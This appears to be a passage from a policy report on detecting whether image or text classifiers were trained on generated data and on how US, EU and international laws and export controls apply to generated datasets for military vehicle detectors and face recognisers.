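Sablayrolles and colleagues pointed out that an ordinary watermark leaves no usable trace in a classifier, because a classifier does not learn patterns that do not help to tell the classes apart. They therefore gave each class its own mark. A classifier turns a picture into a list of numbers, its features, and has one direction in that space for each class. The team chose a secret random direction for each class and changed the pixels very slightly, so that the features of every marked goldfish, for instance, moved a little in the secret goldfish direction. Training then pulled the classifier's own goldfish direction towards the secret one.

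To test a classifier, the auditor measures the cosine similarity between the classifier's direction for each class and the secret direction for that class. With 512 features, the similarity of unrelated directions has a standard deviation of about 0.044. A similarity of 0.2 or more is at least 4.5 standard deviations above zero, which happens by chance about three times in a million. The auditor can then combine the results for all the classes.

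On ImageNet, an auditor who had the model's weights could detect training on marked photographs with a p-value of about 10⁻⁴ when 1 per cent of the photographs were marked. Without the weights, about 20 per cent had to be marked. When the marks were prepared with a network trained on a different kind of picture, the share had to be 10 per cent even with the weights.

This method suits someone who sells or shares a finished dataset, because that person knows the classes and can alter the pictures. Later methods serve the same users. In Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier's *Data Taggants* (2024), the auditor tests a classifier on a few odd pictures. If it was trained on the protected dataset, it tends to give them the labels that the owner secretly assigned. *HoneyImage* (2025) uses verification images that make up 1 per cent of the data. A seller of labelled tank images could adopt such a method,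 but a force that generated its own images would have no reason to.

*Training Data Provenance Verification* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test whether a suspect classifier was trained on a particular generator's images. It works on unmarked images and needs only the labels the classifier gives. The owner uses the generator to make a training set and a test set, trains a "shadow" classifier on the training set, and compares the two classifiers' accuracy on the test set. If the suspect does much worse, it was probably trained on other data. With four generators and three image collections, the method was right more than 99 per cent of the time.

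That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the null hypothesis is the reverse of the one in the watermark tests. The test assumes that the suspect's accuracy is not unusually low, and the suspect is treated as guilty unless the data rule this out. A noisy test therefore produces more accusations. A good classifier trained on photographs could also be wrongly accused, because such classifiers usually recognise generated pictures well. Even a test that was right 99 per cent of the time would often accuse wrongly if few classifiers had used the generator. If 10 of 1,000 had, it would catch about ten and wrongly accuse about ten others.

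*Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a text classifier was trained on generated text by measuring its confidence. A classifier trained on such text tends to be more confident on new generated text. The audit sets its threshold using 20 reference classifiers, some trained on real text and some partly on generated text. It was tried on film-review, news and spam classifiers whose training data was between 10 and 100 per cent generated. With 200 queries and no access to the weights, it was right 87 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With the weights, it was right 94 per cent of the time, falling to 89 per cent when the generated text came from a random mix of four language models. Training the reference classifiers for one audit without the weights cost less than two dollars.

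This is probably the published test closest to the case of the police classifier that looks for calls to strike. It needs few enough resources for screening, but it is wrong about one time in eight without access to the weights and produces no p-value. It can detect that a classifier learned from generated text, but it can't identify whose model wrote that text.

No published test seems to exist for whether object detectors or trackers, the main systems in the military cases, were trained on generated data. A detector trained only on generated images might be identifiable because it performs much worse on photographs. The classifier trained on Qwen-Image pictures, for example, was nearly perfect on those pictures and very poor on photographs. But the useful military detectors are also trained on photographs, which should make that gap much smaller.

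### Open weights and mixed sources

The strongest results assume that the developer marked the data and kept the key, and some also assume that it kept copies of the data. With open weights, the developer has no copies of what users generate, and users decide whether to run a separate marking step. A developer can instead train the model to produce the watermark itself. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that this works for text, but that a model loses the ability after fine-tuning on ordinary text. The Dutch and German teams fine-tuned FLUX before generating images, so if image generators have the same weakness, that step could remove any watermark trained into the model.

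Mixing generated text from several sources weakens the trace each one leaves. Suppose generated text makes up 20 per cent of a training set and comes in equal parts from four services, each with its own watermark key. Each watermark then covers 5 per cent of the set. That is enough for Sander and colleagues' test if the auditor has the model's weights, but the test needs 10 per cent if the auditor has only the model's answers. Each service would also have to run its own test or share its key. Later stages of development can interfere too. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) lists data filtering and further training among the practical obstacles.

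Dilution is less of a problem for small military datasets. The Dutch team's mixture of 24 photographs and 150 generated images per vehicle was 86 per cent generated, far above any of these thresholds. An auditor would still lack a mark, a test that works on detectors, and access to the detector.

### What an auditor could prove today

An auditor could produce convincing evidence that a language model was trained on another model's text if that text had been watermarked by its developer and the suspect model's weights were public. The seller of a specially marked image collection could do the same for a classifier trained on it. In both cases, the evidence would not show who had obtained the data or whether they had broken any terms. A company can also train on generated text without knowing it, since paid annotators sometimes use ChatGPT for their work, as Sander and colleagues note.

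An auditor could prove almost nothing by examining a vehicle detector trained on pictures from a downloaded generator, and the detector's owner would seldom allow an inspection. An enemy that captured a drone might recover the detector's weights but would still have no secret key to test them against.

An experiment could test whether training on generated images can be detected in object detectors. A hosted image service could identify from the prompt which object the customer wants and add a mark tied to that class, as Sablayrolles and colleagues did for photographs. Researchers would train detectors on mixtures with 1, 5, 20 and 80 per cent marked images and test each for the mark twice, once with access to the weights and once with only the boxes and confidence scores. To check that the p-values were accurate, they would also test at least a hundred detectors trained without marked images,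 using photographs, 3D simulation and other generators' pictures.

If the test gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵ at 20 per cent from the detector's boxes alone, regulators could check systems that they can query but not open, such as a camera network bought by a city. If it also needed the detector's weights, it would be useful mainly in court cases and procurement, where a judge or buyer can demand them. Neither result would cover downloaded generators unless researchers also showed that a watermark built into the generator's weights survives fine-tuning on a few dozen photographs and can still be found in a detector trained on the generator's pictures.

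## Which laws reach a generated dataset

Investigators can seldom show that a finished detector learned from generated images, so a law against supplying such images would have to apply when someone makes, sells or publishes them. Most existing laws apply instead to the generator or the finished system. Two hypothetical companies illustrate the problem. The first, in Virginia, uses an open generator to make 10,000 labelled pictures of armoured vehicles seen from above. The second makes 500,000 pictures of 10,000 invented people for training face recognisers. Either company could sell its pictures abroad, use them itself or post them online.

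### Controlled technology and published material

The main US rules on dual-use exports, the Export Administration Regulations, apply to goods, software and technology. They define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, which can include photographs. Labelled pictures of tanks fit that definition fairly well, because building a tank detector requires some pictures of tanks.

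An item can fall under the regulations without needing an export licence. For most destinations, the need for a licence depends on whether the item matches an entry on the Commerce Control List. An entry for technology usually covers only the information that gives a listed product its listed abilities, so if a detector is not on the list, the pictures used to train it generally aren't either. Those pictures fall into a residual class called EAR99, which a seller can export to most countries without a licence, but not to embargoed countries or to organisations on the Entity List.

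Face recognition is closer to being added to the list. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs these controls, proposed an entry for face recognition systems designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning. A technology entry attached to such a listing might cover the second company's generated faces if the company made them for one of these systems.

The regulations do not cover material that a company publishes. The Virginia company may not sell its tank pictures to a blacklisted arms maker, but it may post them on a public website, where the same arms maker can download them. Information counts as published only if people are free to pass it on, so a dataset released only to approved researchers, as some synthetic face collections are, may not qualify, which would subject more cautious developers to tighter rules.

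A separate set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, covers technical data for weapons. Pictures made to train a particular missile's targeting system could fall under these rules, and the company would then need State Department approval for nearly any export.

### The 2020 control on training software

The United States came closest to controlling training data for recognition systems in January 2020. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence to export certain software to any country except Canada. The software trained neural networks to analyse geospatial imagery, such as satellite pictures, and point clouds, which are sets of 3D measurements. It came under the control only if it did four things:

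1. It gave the user a graphical interface for picking out objects, such as vehicles or houses, to collect positive and negative samples.
2. It evened out differences in scale, colour and rotation among the positive samples.
3. It trained a network on the samples to detect the object.
4. It used the trained network to find objects by matching their rotational patterns.

The first two steps turn raw imagery into a labelled training set. The rule therefore controlled a tool for making datasets, but not the datasets themselves. The Virginia company could have sold its generated tank images freely, although a buyer would then have had less need for the controlled tool.

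The law firm Wilson Sonsini advised that software lacking any one of the four functions was probably outside the control, while separate programs that together performed all four were probably inside it. The method that TNO later used for its vehicle images would have been outside, since FLUX has no interface for selecting objects in satellite pictures. The control also applied within the United States, where a company needed a licence to show the source code to a foreign employee, unless the employee was Canadian.

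The Internet Association (2020), a trade group for technology companies, objected that the rule covered widely available machine learning with no connection to national security and would help foreign developers overtake American ones. The group had an interest in a narrower rule, and the law firm's reading suggests that the rule was already narrow. The rule still took some effort to interpret, and Berkeley Lab, a government-funded research laboratory in California, sent its staff a notice explaining the four functions.

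The control was set to last one year, and the Bureau could extend it twice if the government proposed the same control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which some forty states coordinate their export controls. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), the group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, and its shortened talks in 2021 left too little time for the proposal. The Bureau used its second extension, which ran to 6 January 2023. Any further extension required a published finding that it served the national interest.

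The control seems to have lapsed on that date. The Department of Commerce's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still listed the software in June 2026, but with the 2023 expiry date and no amendment since January 2022. The listing doesn't show that the control is still in force, because the same table includes an epoxy whose control was due to expire in 2016. American exporters therefore appear to have worked under this rule for three years while their foreign competitors did not. The same could happen with a control on datasets, since the first country to adopt it has to persuade the others to follow.

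### Model weights and hosted models

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, issued in January 2025, would have controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights, and according to National Law Review, the threshold would also have risen with the size of the largest published model. FLUX.1 [dev], whose weights are published, was therefore outside the rule, regardless of what anyone generated with it.

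Under one part of the rule, data-centre operators could get special approval to receive large numbers of advanced chips, on condition that nobody used the chips to support "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance", among other abuses. An operator who let a secret police force use those chips to generate face images for training might have broken that condition. But the same guidelines did not prevent the "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code", so the police could have downloaded a published dataset instead.

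None of this took effect. The Bureau began withdrawing the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025) reported.

The government went further in June 2026, this time without a general rule. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic shut both models off for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order an escalation and advised developers to consider checking their users'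 nationality.

The government had lifted the controls by 1 July. In MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic says the order followed a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 returned gradually, and Mythos 5 was at first available only to American organisations.

If access to a hosted model is an export, the government can use an order like this one to cut off a supply of generated text or pictures within a day, without having to define a controlled dataset. But it is not obvious that access is an export, and the order did not affect data that users had already saved. The government could not cut off access to an open model in the same way, so Khawam argues that export controls have to work at other points in the supply chain.

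Later that summer the administration finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes it as voluntary in name only. The framework was still secret in mid-October, and Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it covers image generators. Judging by the June order, it is more likely to concern models that are themselves capable of dangerous things than models that only generate good images of tanks.

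### European controls on surveillance exports

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation can restrict exports of surveillance technology that is not on its control list. An exporter needs permission if the authorities warn it that a "cyber-surveillance item" may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. If the exporter discovers such a purpose through its own checks, it must tell the authorities, who decide whether to require permission.

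This rule depends on the buyer's purpose, which suits data that both shops and secret police can use. But the item must also be specially designed for covertly monitoring people through information or telecommunication systems. Under the European Commission's 2024 guidelines, face recognition software for analysing stored video could qualify, but only if it was designed for covert surveillance. A dataset of generated faces does not itself monitor anyone, so it would probably not qualify, even if a European company sold it to the builders of such software.

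The pictures of armoured vehicles might come under a different clause, which covers unlisted items for military use in countries under an arms embargo. A European seller that knew its pictures were going into a weapon for such a country could need permission. As in the United States, the regulation's controls on technology do not cover material already in the public domain.

### What the EU AI Act covers

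The AI Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose models. It contains no general rule for datasets and does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In *Bytes and Battles* (2024), a paper for the Canadian policy institute CIGI, Afina and Grand-Clément of UNIDIR point out that this exclusion ends when someone uses a military system for another purpose. If an army lent its vehicle detector to the border police, the act would begin to apply to the detector, but it would still have no rule on selling the pictures used to train it.

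The act is more relevant to the face company. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security camera footage. The ban does not directly cover generated faces, because they are not scraped. Under the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, it does not cover the photographs used to train the generator either. The guidelines exclude databases that nobody uses to identify the people in them, such as sets for training models, and systems that scrape faces to train a generator of fictitious people.

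The ban therefore does little to stop a developer from scraping photographs, using them to generate faces, and training a recogniser on those faces. European data protection law still applies to the scraped photographs, but probably not to a well-made set of generated faces, which gives European defence ministries a legal reason to prefer the generated ones. Afina and Grand-Clément note that the defence exemptions in data protection law require a case-by-case test of necessity and proportionality, which fits poorly with the need for data in bulk.

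The AI Act also treats most systems that identify people remotely as high-risk. Their developers must use suitable, representative training data, whether real or generated, and document where it came from. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest.

The act mentions synthetic data mostly as a means of protecting people. Developers of high-risk systems may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. The act also requires providers of generators to mark their output in a machine-readable way, mainly to prevent deception. Neither provision controls who may train on generated data.

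### Disclosure in Europe and California

Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of what they trained on. This has applied to new models since August 2025, and older ones have until August 2027. In the Commission's template, developers report synthetic data and, where possible, name the models that produced it. A company that distilled one general language model from another would have to mention this. A tank detector or face recogniser is not a general-purpose model, so its developer has no such duty.

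California's AB 2013 has a similar limit. Since January 2026, developers of generative AI that Californians can use have had to post a description of their training data on their websites, including whether they used synthetic data. They may explain why they needed synthetic data, but they don't have to name the generator. The law exempts systems built for national security, military or defence purposes that are available only to a federal agency. Even without that exemption, it would not have covered the Virginia company's customer, because a detector that draws boxes around tanks is not generative AI.

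Both laws give the public information about the data used to train a generator, but not about the systems trained on its output. Closing that gap would require a disclosure duty on recognition systems. Such a duty would be simple to write for a camera network that a city buys, but close to meaningless for a foreign army.

### International texts on military data

Few governments have written rules on data for military AI. Afina and Grand-Clément found published military data strategies in Canada, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. They note that even the two most recent, the Dutch and the American, called for further policies on matters such as labelling. None of the UN's general data governance initiatives that they reviewed focuses on military uses.

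The paper mentions synthetic data only briefly, but most of its recommendations apply to generated data without much change. It recommends that armed forces and suppliers ask where a dataset came from, who processed it and why, whether anyone has sold it and on what terms, and which country's laws apply. It also suggests data clauses in procurement contracts, standards for documenting datasets, and an official responsible for AI data in each defence ministry.

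CIGI gives the example of a computer vision program that classifies armed people as combatants. In regions where civilians customarily carry weapons, the program would confuse them with fighters. Someone generating pictures of "combatants" from a prompt would build the same mistake into the dataset, with no original photograph to reveal it. A record of the prompts would help a military lawyer find the error.

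These recommendations could improve the conduct of armies that want to obey the law of war, but they would not stop a supplier from selling a dataset. Afina and Grand-Clément do not propose a trade control, though a UNIDIR colleague asked whether states should put some synthetic datasets on their export lists.

Governments have been slow to agree on rules for military AI. The main forum outside the UN is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). More than 50 states endorsed its first call to action in 2023. At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The UN General Assembly adopted resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025, the second of which set up informal discussions in Geneva for 2026. None of these texts legally requires anyone to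 restrict a dataset.

The table sets out what each law or text applies to and what it would do about the two invented sets.

| Law or text | Applies to | Armoured vehicles | Invented faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export regulations | Goods, software and unpublished information | Licence only for certain buyers and countries | The same, unless made for a listed system |
| US control of 2020, apparently lapsed | Software for training | None | None |
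| US weights rule of 2025, withdrawn | Closed models, and some uses of chips | None | A possible breach if made on approved chips for unlawful surveillance |
| US order of June 2026, lifted | Access to two hosted models | None, unless made with those models | The same |
| EU dual-use regulation | Items, depending on their design and the buyer's purpose | Possible licence for military use in an embargoed country | Probably none |
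| EU AI Act | Systems, general-purpose models and some uses | None for purely military systems | Data quality duties for the recogniser's developer |
| California's AB 2013 | Generative systems open to the public | None | None |
| CIGI proposals | Data practices of armed forces and suppliers | Voluntary records | Voluntary records |
| REAIM and UN texts | Conduct of states | Voluntary | Voluntary |

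H.R. 8283, the House bill against distillation, would create a law that applies based on how someone obtained a model's outputs. For now, a government that wanted to require licenses for generated datasets would have to write a new rule, most likely a new entry on an export list.

### What a dataset control would cost

The burden of a control would depend mostly on how the control-list entry described the data. A government could control all generated training images, only images of certain subjects, or only labelled images of named weapons.

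An export control on all generated training images would affect medicine. Generated pictures of skin lesions, for example, can improve diagnosis if experts correct the generator. Hospitals in different countries could need a licence to share these pictures, which have no military value. Some health researchers already face a presumption that synthetic records are personal data, and an export licence would be a second barrier to sharing the same files. A control based on subject matter would leave medicine almost entirely unaffected.

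Controlling datasets by subject would hinder the development of driving software, because its training data, like a surveillance tracker's, shows vehicles and pedestrians in streets. The 2020 rule gave vehicles as an example of the objects that the software it covered could identify. Developers use generated clips, such as NVIDIA's, to train driving software for rare conditions like fog or snow. The loss in safety is hard to estimate, because carmakers could still generate data within their own countries, and nobody has worked out how many crashes the gains in detection would prevent. Delay might be the larger problem. A team that regenerates its training set every week would need either a new licence each time or a broad one that gave officials little control.

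The control's effect on published research would depend on whether it kept the exception for publication. If it did, researchers could keep posting datasets, but anyone could avoid the rule by publishing theirs. If it did not, a university would need permission to publish a set of game footage or invented faces, and perhaps to give a foreign doctoral student access to it, as companies did for source code under the 2020 rule. Other researchers could not check results that depended on the data.

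In the United States, removing the exception would probably also be unlawful in some cases. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing system. Pictures are a more familiar form of expression than weights. A court might still treat a million labelled images of car parks as a tool, but the government would find it harder to defend requiring a licence to publish them than requiring one to sell them privately.

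A list of named weapons with an exception for publication would burden civilians very little. It would also achieve little for common vehicles, because the generated images at TNO replaced only a few extra photographs, which a buyer could quickly find on the web.

### Evidence that would justify the cost

The Bureau of Industry and Security could start with its own records in judging a control on dataset exports. For three years it licensed exports of software that helped people make and use training sets for recognising objects from above. It knows how many companies applied, how long they waited, how many it refused and who the refused buyers were. If intelligence agencies also know whether those buyers found a substitute, the government has most of what it needs to judge a similar control on datasets. The bureau could publish totals without naming anyone.

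A replacement test would supply the other half of the evidence. A defence laboratory could buy a checked set of generated drone-view images of a rarely photographed vehicle and train a detector on it. It would then give three engineers without military access an open generator, the web and a modest budget, and ask them to match the detector's score on the same hidden test. If they succeeded in two weeks, requiring a licence for the dataset would mostly delay honest buyers. If they were still well behind after six months, refusing a licence would give the vehicle's owner half a year to respond, for example by changing its camouflage.

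A control's delay to civilian projects can be weighed against its delay to dangerous buyers. Suppose a control led to 300 civilian applications a year, each taking six weeks, and to three refusals of dangerous buyers. Civilian projects would wait a total of 1,800 weeks. If each refused buyer could replace the data in two weeks, the control would delay them by six weeks in all. If each needed a year, the delay would be 156 weeks, and the decision would depend on how the harm of delaying a clinic or carmaker by a week compares with the benefit to the people the buyer would have targeted. Some governments might accept 1,800 weeks of civilian waiting to delay dangerous buyers by 156 weeks, but it would be hard to defend accepting it to delay them by six.

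The figures would favor control more if most of the civilian license applications disappeared, which is the argument for listing only named weapons. They would favor it less if other producing countries did not adopt the control, as happened with the 2020 rule. A government could therefore limit its risk by passing a narrow control for a fixed period, publishing the number of applications and refusals each year, and letting the control expire unless the replacement test had shown a real delay.
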